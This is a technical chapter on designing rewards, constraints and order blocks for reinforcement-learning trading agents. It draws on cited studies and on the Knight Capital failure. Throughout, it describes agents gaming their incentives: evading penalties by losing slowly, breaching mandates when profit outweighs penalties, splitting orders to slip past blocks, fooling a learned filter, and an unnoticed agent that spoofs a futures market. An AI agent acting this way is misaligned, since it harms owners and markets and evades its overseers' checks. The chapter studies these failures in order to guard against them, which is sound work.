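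Drawdown penalties address the losses that many owners notice most. The designer can subtract an amount from the reward in proportion to the drawdown, either at every step or only when the drawdown increases. If an account falls 10 per cent below its peak and stays there for 100 daily steps, a penalty at every step applies 100 times, so one early loss can outweigh everything the agent does afterwards. A penalty on increases applies only while the account is falling.

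*Realistic Market Impact Modeling* combines its differential Sharpe reward with a penalty on the squared daily increase in drawdown. Because the increase is squared, the agent can avoid most of the penalty by losing money slowly. A fall of 10 percentage points in one day gives a penalty of 0.01 times the weight. Ten daily falls of 1 point give a total penalty of 0.001 times the weight, although the owner loses the same amount.

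Whichever version the designer chooses, the agent needs to observe its current drawdown. Two accounts with the same cash and shares can have different past peak values, and an agent that can't tell them apart can't learn when the penalty applies.

### CVaR and the problem of changing plans

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a given percentage of the worst cases. If an agent loses 60 in one case out of 100 and gains 1 in the others, its 5 per cent CVaR is (60 − 4)/5, or 11.2. The common alternative, value at risk, is only the loss at the edge of the worst 5 per cent. In this example, the result at that edge is a gain of 1, and it would be the same if the rare loss were ten times as large.

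CVaR ignores outcomes outside the chosen worst percentage, and because it averages the outcomes within it, it can understate the risk of ruin. If CVaR covers the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole account adds only about 2 percentage points to it. Training is also slow, because only one episode in 20 provides information about those outcomes.

Another difficulty with a CVaR target is that the best plan at the start may not be the best plan later. Suppose an agent aims to minimise its 10 per cent CVaR. The market has a 10 per cent chance of turning bad, and the agent loses nothing if it doesn't. In a bad market, the agent can hedge and lose exactly 20, or wait, with a 90 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50.

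At the start, the worst 10 per cent of cases are the ones in which the market turns bad. In these cases, waiting costs 14 on average and hedging costs 20, so the agent should plan to wait. Once the market has turned bad, the worst 10 per cent of the remaining cases are the ones in which waiting costs 50, so by the same target the agent should now hedge.

There are two usual remedies. The first uses a formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000. For a loss L and a tail probability p,

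CVaR = the minimum over c of: c + (average of max(0, L − c)) / p

If the designer fixes c and lets the agent observe its losses so far, the agent can minimise the average loss beyond c and keep to its original plan. With c = 10, the average loss beyond the threshold in the bad market is 4 for waiting and 10 for hedging, so the agent still waits. The second remedy is to recalculate CVaR at every step and plan with those values from the beginning. The agent then knows it will hedge, but over many steps this method becomes very cautious because it repeatedly takes the tail of a tail. The fixed threshold suits an owner who cares about the whole year's result, while the step-by-step version is closer to what an owner wants if they would judge the agent again after each bad month.

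### A strategy that looks riskless

Changing the reward formula doesn't help when the training data don't include the danger. Suppose a strategy earns 1 per cent in 99 months out of 100 and loses 60 per cent in the other. The probability that a 60-month training record contains no such loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent.

| Measure | Record without a crash | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per month | 1% | 0.39% |
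| Log growth per month | 1.00% | 0.07% |
| Standard deviation per month | 0 | 6.1% |
| Sharpe ratio per year | unlimited | 0.22 |
| Largest drawdown | 0 | 60% or more, eventually |
| 5% CVaR per month | a gain of 1% | a loss of 11.2% |

Every measure in the table, including log growth, is wrong on the crash-free record. An agent trained on that record with a log-wealth reward would borrow as much as it could to invest in the strategy. With the true probabilities, the Kelly fraction is 65 per cent of wealth, which gives growth of 0.15 per cent a month. Investing everything, even without borrowing, cuts that to 0.07 per cent. A record with exactly one crash is misleading in the other direction, because its average return is slightly negative. Sixty clean months don't show that crashes are rare, because even if the chance of a crash were 5 per cent a month, about one in 22 60-month records would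 have no crash.

The strategy's returns resemble those of an insurer that collects small premiums and occasionally pays an enormous claim. An agent can get this pattern by selling put options, which oblige it to compensate the buyer if a price falls below a set level. It can also get it without options, for example by betting 1 per cent of its account on a fair coin and doubling the stake after each loss, stopping at the first win or after six losses in a row. Each round gains 1 per cent with a probability of 63/64 and otherwise loses 63 per cent. The bets have an expected profit of zero, yet the agent has a 39 per cent chance of completing 60 rounds without a losing round. Buying more of a share each time its price falls has a similar effect.

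Investors have long had this problem with human fund managers. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* shows that no pay scheme based only on returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses doesn't solve the problem unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

Unlike a fund's investors, the designer of a trading agent can inspect every position. One useful check is to calculate how much the account would lose if prices fell by 30 per cent overnight. The designer can also add artificial crashes to the training data, but this requires guessing how often crashes happen. With two crashes in 100 months instead of one, the strategy's average return falls to −0.22 per cent, and an agent that maximises log wealth would not use it.

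### A measure that is harder to game

The economists William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch asked whether any performance measure could withstand this kind of gaming. Their paper *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2002) starts from the premise that anyone judged by a measure has a reason to game it. The version published in 2007 shows that gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when trading costs are high.

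They wanted a measure that a manager without any special information could not expect to raise by departing from the benchmark portfolio. Their answer is

Θ = [1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt)] × ln(average of ((1 + R)/(1 + R_f))^(1−ρ))

R is the portfolio's return in a period, R_f is the return on cash, Δt is the length of the period in years, and ρ sets the aversion to risk. The result is the risk-free yearly return above cash that an investor with this aversion would consider as good as the portfolio. Goetzmann and colleagues choose ρ so that an uninformed investor does best by holding the benchmark. For a benchmark with an excess return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 15 per cent, ρ is 0.06/0.15², or about 2.7. *What a difference a PhD makes* (2013), a study of investment products, uses ρ = 3.

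The average inside the logarithm is power utility in another form. The logarithm and the division by Δt don't affect which policy comes first, so over a fixed number of steps a designer can use

reward = [((1 + R)/(1 + R_f))^(1−ρ) − 1] / (1 − ρ)

These rewards can be summed across steps, unlike Sharpe ratios, and each depends only on the return in its step, not on the agent's current wealth. As ρ approaches 1, the formula becomes the log-wealth reward measured against cash. When ρ is 1 or more, a total loss still scores minus infinity, so the log-wealth reward's training problem remains.

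The crash strategy shows what a larger ρ does.

| Reward | For a gain of 1% | For a loss of 60% | Good months that one crash cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain return | 0.0100 | −0.600 | 60 |
| Log wealth | 0.0100 | −0.916 | 92 |
| Manipulation-proof, ρ = 3 | 0.0099 | −2.625 | 266 |

The strategy has 99 good months for each crash, so the reward with ρ = 3 rejects it at full size while the others accept it. The strategy's true score is −19.5 per cent a year. An agent that can mix the strategy with cash puts only 25 per cent of its wealth into the strategy. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* likewise finds that the measure penalises the risk of rare losses, which variance does not capture.

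The measure gives less protection against gaming than its name implies. Gaming it doesn't raise the score on average over all the records that could occur, but a designer usually has only one record, which may not include a crash. On 60 months without a crash, the strategy scores +11.9 per cent a year, the same as a truly riskless investment.

A clean record can still raise suspicion. In *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, Rácz describes the doubt ratio, which estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be for the record to lose its appeal. When returns are modest, the ratio is about 2μ/σ². It is 3 for the share with an excess return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. It is 200 for a crash-free record of the strategy with ordinary monthly noise of 1 percentage point added. A ratio that high may come from real skill, but it is a reason to inspect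 the agent's positions.

### Tests of recent designs

A new risk-adjusted reward is worth its complexity only if it beats a plain log-wealth reward by more than the results vary between training runs, using the same data and learning algorithm. Few studies make that comparison.

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, don't. Their reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

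reward = w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × (average return − benchmark's average return)/β + w₄ × (annual return − cash return)/β

Beta (β) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The last fraction, known as the Treynor ratio, divides excess return by beta, so a small positive return can score highly if beta is close to zero. An index fund with an excess return of 6 per cent and a beta of 1 scores 0.06, while a portfolio with an excess return of 1 per cent and a beta of 0.02 scores 0.50. An excess return of −5 per cent with a beta of −0.1 also scores 0.50, so the agent is rewarded for losing money. The researchers assume that beta stays between 0.3 and 3, but their agent can sell short and nothing in the reward keeps beta in that range.

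The paper reports a peak profit of 42 per cent on NVIDIA shares, compared with 38 per cent for competing algorithms on a trading platform, and a largest drawdown of 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent. It doesn't give results for an agent trained on log wealth or show how much results varied between runs. The differences could come from the algorithm, the choice of stocks or luck.

In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) trained trading agents with a reward equal to the daily gain as a share of starting wealth, multiplied by 0.0001, minus 0.1 times the squared drawdown. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far the policy can change in one update, and repeated the training 21 times. On 30 technology-heavy US stocks from 2019 to 2023, the agents had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.92, with a standard deviation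 of 0.10 between runs, compared with 1.03 for holding the stocks. The main agent's largest drawdown was 42.5 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for holding. In the crash of March and April 2020, when a drawdown penalty should have been most useful, the main agent lost 9.8 per cent while the stocks gained 2.5 per cent.

This result is surprising given the printed formula. A gain of 1 per cent adds 0.000001 to the reward, while each day spent 1 per cent below the peak subtracts 0.00001, ten times as much. An agent that maximised this reward would rarely move out of cash. Either the code scales the terms differently or training failed to find the best policy. The agent's listed observations also leave out its peak wealth, so it could not calculate its penalty exactly. Yerra and Allam trained no agent without the drawdown penalty, so their study can't show whether the penalty helped.

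Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, did include log-wealth agents. Their system trades SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and calculates a target position w* from recent price trends and the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility. The target ranges from fully invested in a calm rising market to a short position of 80 per cent in a crisis. The position actually held, w, is 40 per cent the agent's choice and 60 per cent the target. The reward is

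ln(V_new/V_old) − λ × increase in drawdown − 0.02(w − w*)² − 0.0015 × |change in w|

where λ rises from 0.05 to as much as 0.125 when the VIX is unusually high. The drawdown term is therefore weak, since it adds at most an eighth to the cost of a new loss. The target term is much stronger. Holding 40 per cent in shares when the target is zero costs 0.0032 a day, as much as a daily loss of 0.32 per cent. The agent mostly learns to follow the rule.

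Duong and Huynh trained their agents on data from 2010 to 2017 and tested them on 2020 to 2022. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the Sharpe ratio. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a learning algorithm that reuses past experience and encourages varied actions.

| Agent | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, log wealth | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 17.8% | 34.1% |
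| PPO, variance penalty | −0.37 ± 0.21 | −11.3% | 22.6% |
| PPO, penalty on drawdown level | 0.13 ± 0.39 | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| PPO-HRAP | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 27.3% | 18.8% |
| SAC, log wealth | 0.86 ± 0.24 | 19.8% | 4.7% |

PPO-HRAP beats PPO with log wealth by far more than the variation between runs, but this isn't evidence for its reward, because PPO-HRAP also replaces 60 per cent of every decision with a fixed rule. A fair test would give the log-wealth agent the same rule, and the researchers didn't run one. They acknowledge that SAC with plain log wealth had the better average Sharpe ratio and drawdown, though it earned less.

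The first three rows differ almost only in the reward. Both penalties lowered the average Sharpe ratio and made the results less consistent, and the drawdown penalty didn't even reduce the average drawdown. The drop in Sharpe ratio is large compared with the variation between runs for the variance penalty, but not for the drawdown penalty. In Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar's 2026 comparison on FTSE data, by contrast, risk-aware rewards produced steadier policies. The two studies used different data and penalty weights, so they can't establish whether risk penalties help in general.

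Duong and Huynh's figures are also inconsistent. The paper's main results, which come from one of the five random seeds, give SAC a largest drawdown of 34.1 per cent. But the average across the five seeds is 4.7 per cent, so the five drawdowns add up to only 23.5 and can't include one of 34.1. The SAC result in particular needs to be repeated independently.

### Choosing the weights

Duong and Huynh describe the practical difficulty well: mild penalties leave the agent almost fully invested, while strong ones can push it close to zero or into short positions. Part of the reason lies in the shape of the penalty. Take again the share with an excess return of 6 per cent and a volatility of 20. If the penalty is λ times the standard deviation, a position f scores

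0.06f − 0.20λf

Both terms are proportional to f, so the agent takes the largest position it can when λ is below 0.3 and holds cash when λ is above 0.3, and no weight makes it choose half. A variance penalty grows with the square of the position, so the best position shrinks gradually as λ rises. A penalty on the level of drawdown behaves more like one on the standard deviation, because halving a small position roughly halves its drawdown. This may be why Duong and Huynh's drawdown penalty had no visible effect with two other index funds, where the agent's results were identical to holding the fund.

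The right weight also depends on the length of a step, because average return grows in proportion to time but standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. In this example, the tipping point for λ falls from 0.3 with yearly steps to 0.019 with daily steps. A weight of λ = 0.1, which is a mild penalty in a model with yearly steps, would therefore stop the agent from trading if copied into a model with daily steps.

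Training can push the agent into cash even when the penalty weight would allow some profitable trades. A new agent trades more or less at random, so it pays trading costs and incurs penalties, while holding cash earns a reward of zero. If the penalty is large, the agent may settle on cash before it finds anything worth trading, and then trade too little to learn more. Starting with a small penalty and raising it during training can help. A low drawdown at the end of training may only mean that the agent is holding cash, so the designer should also check how often it trades and how large its positions are.

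Owners can rarely name a value for λ, but they can choose between results. The designer can train several agents at each of a range of λ values and show the owner the resulting growth and drawdowns, including those in simulated crashes. Drawdowns still need separate attention if the owner wants to maximize the Sharpe ratio, because *Realistic Market Impact Modeling* found that tuning its agents for a better Sharpe ratio could make their drawdowns worse.

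Even with a carefully chosen weight, the agent will accept any drawdown that brings enough extra return. If each percentage point of new drawdown lowers the reward as much as a tenth of a point of return raises it, the agent will accept a 30-point drawdown in exchange for more than 3 points of extra return, even if the owner can't afford to lose 30 per cent.

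## Limits that profit cannot outweigh

An owner who can't afford to lose 30 per cent of their capital needs a limit that holds however much the agent could earn by breaking it. A designer can put a limit in three places. A penalty subtracts an amount from the reward for each breach. A constraint is a separate condition that the policy is trained to satisfy while maximising the reward. An order block is a check outside the agent that rejects a forbidden order before it reaches the market.

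### The price of a breach

Suppose the owner allows at most 30 per cent of the account in any one share, and the designer subtracts 0.05 from the log-wealth reward whenever the agent holds more. If the agent expects an oversized position to earn an extra 0.08, it will break the limit for a net gain of 0.03. Doubling the penalty to 0.10 stops that trade, but not one with an expected gain of 0.12. A fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to keep the breach small, because the penalty is the same at 60 per cent as at 31. A penalty proportional to the excess corrects this, but it penalises small breaches very little.

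Expected profit can outweigh even an enormous penalty when a breach is uncertain. Suppose the penalty for breaking a drawdown limit is 5, far more than any ordinary trade could earn. A trade with a 1 per cent chance of breaking the limit then has an expected penalty of only 0.05, so the agent still accepts it if the expected profit is 0.08.

A penalty that profit can outweigh is appropriate when the owner would accept more of what is penalized for enough money, as with a market maker's inventory. It should not be used to enforce an investment mandate, the document in which a client tells a manager what the portfolio may hold. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) points out that good results do not excuse a breach of the mandate.

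### Training with a constraint

The standard way to state a limit separately from the reward is the constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of the loop in which an agent observes, acts and receives a reward.) The constrained version adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures whatever the owner wants to limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the problem as

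maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit. Both totals are normally discounted.

The most common training method, Lagrangian training, turns this back into an ordinary reward with an adjustable penalty. The size of the penalty is the multiplier, λ, and training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy using the reward R − λC, where C is the cost in each step.
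2. Run the policy and measure its cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below, using new λ = max(0, λ + α(cost − d)), where α sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose the agent has a chance to break its position limit every day, and the extra reward it expects from doing so is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.10. The cost is 1 on a day with a breach and 0 otherwise, and the owner tolerates breaches on 5 per cent of days. The agent breaks the limit whenever the expected gain exceeds λ. With α = 0.05 and λ starting at zero, training goes as follows. The last two columns show what happens if the policy takes one extra round to respond to each change in λ.

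| Round | λ, immediate response | Days in breach | λ, late response | Days in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.048 | 53% | 0.048 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.071 | 29% | 0.095 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 17% | 0.119 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.089 | 11% | 0.119 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 5% | 0.106 | 0% |

With an immediate response, λ settles at 0.095. The method finds the penalty that reduces breaches to the permitted rate, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. But the agent still breaks the limit on one day in 20, choosing the days when doing so is most profitable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accurately describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

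### What the constraint doesn't guarantee

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that Lagrangian training converges to the best policy within the limit if it has unlimited data. However, the limit applies to an average, so it can permit rare but large risks. Suppose the owner limits the average amount by which leverage exceeds 1 to 0.02. The agent can comply with leverage of 1.02 every day, or with leverage of 3 on one day in 100 and 1 on the others. In the second case, if its holdings fall by one third on a day when leverage is 3, the account is wiped out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that the best solution is sometimes a mixture of policies, so an agent could meet its limit by mostly following a cautious policy and occasionally a reckless one.

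Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a breach on day 300 of an episode counts 5 per cent as much as one on the first day. A designer who wants the limit to apply equally throughout the episode should leave the costs undiscounted, or at least check the undiscounted costs after training.

The agent may also pass through many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect, because, as Stooke and colleagues explain, proofs of convergence require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. These violations do no harm in a simulator, and some designs allow them deliberately. In *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (2026), the agent may try short positions while it learns, but its average action must not be short. Once deployed, the agent always takes that average action, so it never sells short. An agent that learns with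 real money must stay within the limit during training as well.

The late response in the table shows why the multiplier can oscillate. While the policy is still adjusting, λ keeps rising and overshoots to 0.119. The agent then commits no breaches for nine rounds, giving up profits the owner would have allowed, until λ falls far enough for breaches to return. Stooke and colleagues reduce these swings by making the penalty depend on the current excess cost and how fast the cost is rising, as well as on the accumulated excess. Their method greatly reduced violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

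Another approach gives each situation its own multiplier, so that a breach can be penalized more heavily in a crash than on a quiet day. This comes closer to enforcing the limit at every step, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that separate multipliers make the oscillation worse and calls stable training an open challenge.

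*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared two agents in simulated control tasks: a Lagrangian agent and one whose dangerous actions were overridden by a separate program. The Lagrangian agent's best saved version had a hard-violation rate of 8 per cent when balancing a pendulum and 35 per cent when flying a drone. By the end of training, the rates had risen to 43 and 59 per cent, though the pendulum result varied greatly between runs. The override kept the rate at zero by construction. The tasks did not involve trading, but nothing about markets makes the Lagrangian agent's multiplier easier to tune.

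### Constrained trading agents

Finance has few published tests of constraints. *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) treats an options market maker as a constrained problem, with a penalty based on how far its quoted prices allow other traders a riskless profit. Unusually, the agent chooses part of the penalty multiplier itself at each step, whereas in ordinary Lagrangian training it has no control over the multiplier. The paper acknowledges that the immediate reward pushes this part towards zero, but argues that long-term rewards can keep it positive. That can only work if a higher multiplier improves later rewards. Otherwise, the agent does best by keeping the penalty for its own breaches as small as possible.

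In the most informative test, by Yıldız and colleagues, agents divide an account among ten funds that hold shares, bonds or commodities, under a mandate of six rules. The limits depend on the state of the market, which a statistical model classifies each day as bull, bear or crisis. For example, shares must make up 40 to 80 per cent of the portfolio in a bull market, but no more than 30 per cent in a crisis. The researchers trained the agents with PPO on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to May 2026, with nothing to correct their choices.

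One agent had a penalty in its reward, while another had a separate safety term in its training objective. To calculate that term, training drew eight portfolios from the policy at each step and gave each a score near 1 if the portfolio obeyed all the rules and near 0 if it broke them badly. The safety term was the negative logarithm of the average score, and training adjusted the policy directly to reduce it.

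| Strategy | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without limits | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| PPO with a reward penalty | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| PPO with the safety term | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, no learning | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
| Fixed rule that obeys the mandate | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The safety term clearly did better than the penalty, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The researchers report six weights for the safety term and only one for the penalty, and they didn't test a Lagrangian agent. The safety term is also still one part of a sum, so profit can still offset it. Raising its weight above a certain point didn't bring breaches below about 5 per cent.

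The last two rows make the trained agents look less impressive. A portfolio with equal amounts in all ten funds broke the mandate only on the 97 crisis days, not many more than the safety-term agent's total of about 65. The fixed rule, which starts from equal weights and moves to an allowed portfolio when necessary, never broke the mandate and had a better Sharpe ratio than any of the trained agents. The simulation ignored trading costs and covered a single test period, so the returns may not carry over to other markets. The compliance result is more general, because a program that can check a rule exactly from the portfolio weights can also enforce it exactly. Yıldız and colleagues call enforcement at the time of trading "non-negotiable" in production, and recommend their method as a way to reduce how often that enforcement has to intervene.

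### A floor under the account

A drawdown limit is harder to enforce than a limit on weights, because the market can break it without the agent placing an order. The agent therefore has to reduce its risk before it reaches the limit. In 1993 Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou worked out how an investor should do this if the account must never fall below a fixed share k of its highest value so far. With W for current wealth and M for the peak, the amount to hold in the risky asset is

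position = multiple × (W − kM)

The term in brackets is the cushion, the wealth above the floor. For an investor who wants maximum growth, the multiple is the Kelly fraction, μ/σ².

The share from earlier sections has a multiple of 1.5. If the account is at its peak of 100,000 and the owner will accept a drawdown of 20 per cent, the floor is 80,000, the cushion is 20,000 and the position is 1.5 times the cushion, or 30,000. If the share then falls by 10 per cent, the account drops to 97,000 and the cushion to 17,000. The rule now gives a position of 25,500, so the agent sells 1,500 of the 27,000 it still holds. After ten such falls, the share has lost 65 per cent of its value, but the account holds about 83,900. When the account reaches a new peak, the floor rises with it.

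This protection depends on being able to sell as the price falls. If another asset has an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 10 per cent, the multiple is 5, and the same cushion of 20,000 supports a position of 100,000. If the price falls by 5 per cent six times and the system can reduce its position after each fall, the price ends about 26 per cent lower and the account holds about 83,600. If the price instead falls by 25 per cent overnight, the account opens at 75,000, which is 5,000 below the floor.

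In general, a sudden fall of more than 1 divided by the multiple breaks the floor. An owner who wants to survive an overnight fall of 30 per cent should cap the multiple at 3.3, even if the growth formula gives a higher figure. The cap matters most after a calm period, when a low estimate of volatility produces a high multiple. Buying put options can also protect against a sudden fall, at a cost.

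The code should also set the position to zero whenever the account is at or below the floor. Otherwise, with the account at 75,000, the formula gives a position of 5 × (−5,000), or −25,000, and a program that follows it literally will sell short just after a crash. With the position held at zero, the agent can't recover its losses by trading, so the owner has to decide whether to set a new floor or stop.

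### Order blocks

A program that enforces such rules doesn't need to predict anything, so it can be short and separate from the agent. It compares each order with a few fixed limits just before the order goes to the exchange. The numbers below are only examples.

| Limit | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Holdings plus unfilled buy orders may not exceed 1,000 shares | Losses on shares the agent already holds |
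| Order size | No order above 500 shares | Many small orders in quick succession |
| Price | No buy order more than 5% above the best offer | A price that the agent has already pushed up |
| Loss | No new risk after losing 2% of the account in a day | A sudden gap that goes far beyond 2% |

Position limits have to count unfilled orders. If an agent with a limit of 1,000 shares holds 900 and sends three orders for 100 each, every order passes when checked only against the 900, but together they could take the position to 1,200. The checks should also allow orders that reduce a position, because a loss limit that rejects every order would prevent the agent from selling the position that is losing money.

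Stopping new purchases also does not reduce existing risk. Yerra and Allam's simulator stopped their agent from buying when a market turbulence index passed a threshold, yet the agent still had the large drawdown mentioned earlier.

The last resort is a kill switch, which cancels all of the firm's unfilled orders and rejects new ones. It should work even if the trading program has stopped responding, so it needs its own connection to the broker or exchange. The firm must also decide in advance what to do with its remaining positions, since keeping them leaves it exposed and selling them quickly can move the price. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a 2024 speech that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch.

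### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had several of these limits on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million anyway. The program at fault, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was not a learning system. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

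Knight was updating SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. During the update, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

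When the market opened, orders with the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It kept sending small orders because it no longer registered when the original orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in short positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

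Most of Knight's checks ran before orders reached SMARS, so they couldn't catch an error inside it. No check compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered. SMARS had a price limit of 9.5 per cent from the best quote, but the limit didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight's monitoring screen relied on people to notice a problem, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some strategies that lost too much money, but it didn't cover SMARS.

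Knight's staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't normally review such messages as they arrived. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

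Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets, according to the SEC (2013). An agent with a perfect reward would have lost the same money if its orders had gone through Knight's router. The main lesson for a designer is that a block has to be the last program an order passes through and has to count the orders that actually leave.

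### Should the agent train with its blocks?

Blocking certain orders only after training can make an agent's trading riskier. Suppose the agent has learned to buy 50,000 worth of one bank's shares and sell short 50,000 worth of another's, so that if both fall, the gain on the short sale roughly offsets the loss on the purchase. If a block rejects the short sale, only the purchase goes through, and the agent loses 5,000 when both shares fall by 10 per cent. The agent may also keep sending the rejected order, because nothing it observes has changed.

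Robotics research describes the same difficulty. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that corrected actions lead to situations the training data may not cover. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that a policy that ignores the limits triggers frequent corrections, which can pull it far from its intended behaviour.

The designer can remedy this by including the blocks in the simulator. For simple rules, the designer can remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices at every step, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in small grid worlds. The agent then learns to trade well within the limits, but it doesn't necessarily learn to respect them. If the block cuts any request above 30 per cent down to 30, asking for 80 gives the same result as asking for 30, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller request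 and will need the block for as long as it trades.

A penalty for each blocked order would give the agent a reason to choose permitted orders. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists designs with a fixed penalty and others with a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. The penalty can be small because a blocked order earns no profit to offset it. Even a penalty of 0.001 makes the permitted order the better choice, whereas a penalty of 0.05 without blocking did not.

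A penalty for blocked orders rewards the agent for avoiding the block, which isn't always the same as obeying the rule. An agent with a limit of 500 shares an order can avoid the penalty by sending ten orders of 100. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an agent's response to a block depends on its learning algorithm. Standard Q-learning behaves as if the block didn't exist and keeps trying the forbidden action, while methods that search directly for the highest total reward adapt to the block and may find a way round it. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter that was a trained model.

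A small penalty therefore makes sense for rules that a program can check exactly, such as a limit on total position. It is riskier when the check sometimes misses violations, because the agent can learn which ones get through. Langlois and Everitt argue that an agent that openly keeps trying forbidden actions may even be preferable, since its overseers can see that the reward is wrong. With or without a penalty, the firm should record every blocked order, and a sudden rise in blocked orders is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

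## What manipulation rules forbid, and what a program can check

A program that blocks orders can enforce a rule only if it can tell from the order and the account whether the order breaks the rule. Most rules against market manipulation can't be checked this way, because whether an order is legal can depend on why someone placed it, what they did a second later or how other traders were likely to read it. American and European law weigh these factors differently.

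Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and rewards it only for profit after costs. The highest buy order is at 99.95, the lowest sell order is at 100.05, and the agent wants to buy 500 contracts. It first places sell orders for 10,000 contracts at 100.10 and above. Other traders conclude that a big seller has arrived and lower their prices, so the agent buys its 500 contracts at 99.95 and cancels its sell orders. This saves 0.10 a contract, or 50 in total. The agent does this 2,000 times in a month, saving 100,000, and the large orders almost never trade. Nobody at the firm planned this or has noticed it.

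### The American rules ask about state of mind

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures trading in the United States. In 2010 Congress added a ban on spoofing, defined as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), does not add a requirement of manipulative intent, so a trader who intends to cancel can violate the ban without intending to move the price. A single instance can be a violation. Recklessness isn't enough, and a trader who places an order in good faith and then cancels it has not spoofed.

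Neighbouring rules require different states of mind. The last row gives the main European rule for comparison.

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, violating bids or offers | Buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid | None |
| Commodity Exchange Act, closing period | Disorderly trading while the settlement price is being set | Recklessness |
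| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | Placing orders in order to cancel them | Intent to cancel |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Using a manipulative or deceptive device | Recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a price or creates active trading | The purpose of inducing others to trade |
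| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), and Rule 10b-5 | Using a manipulative or deceptive device | Intent or, in the appeals courts, recklessness |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Giving misleading signals or securing an artificial price | None |

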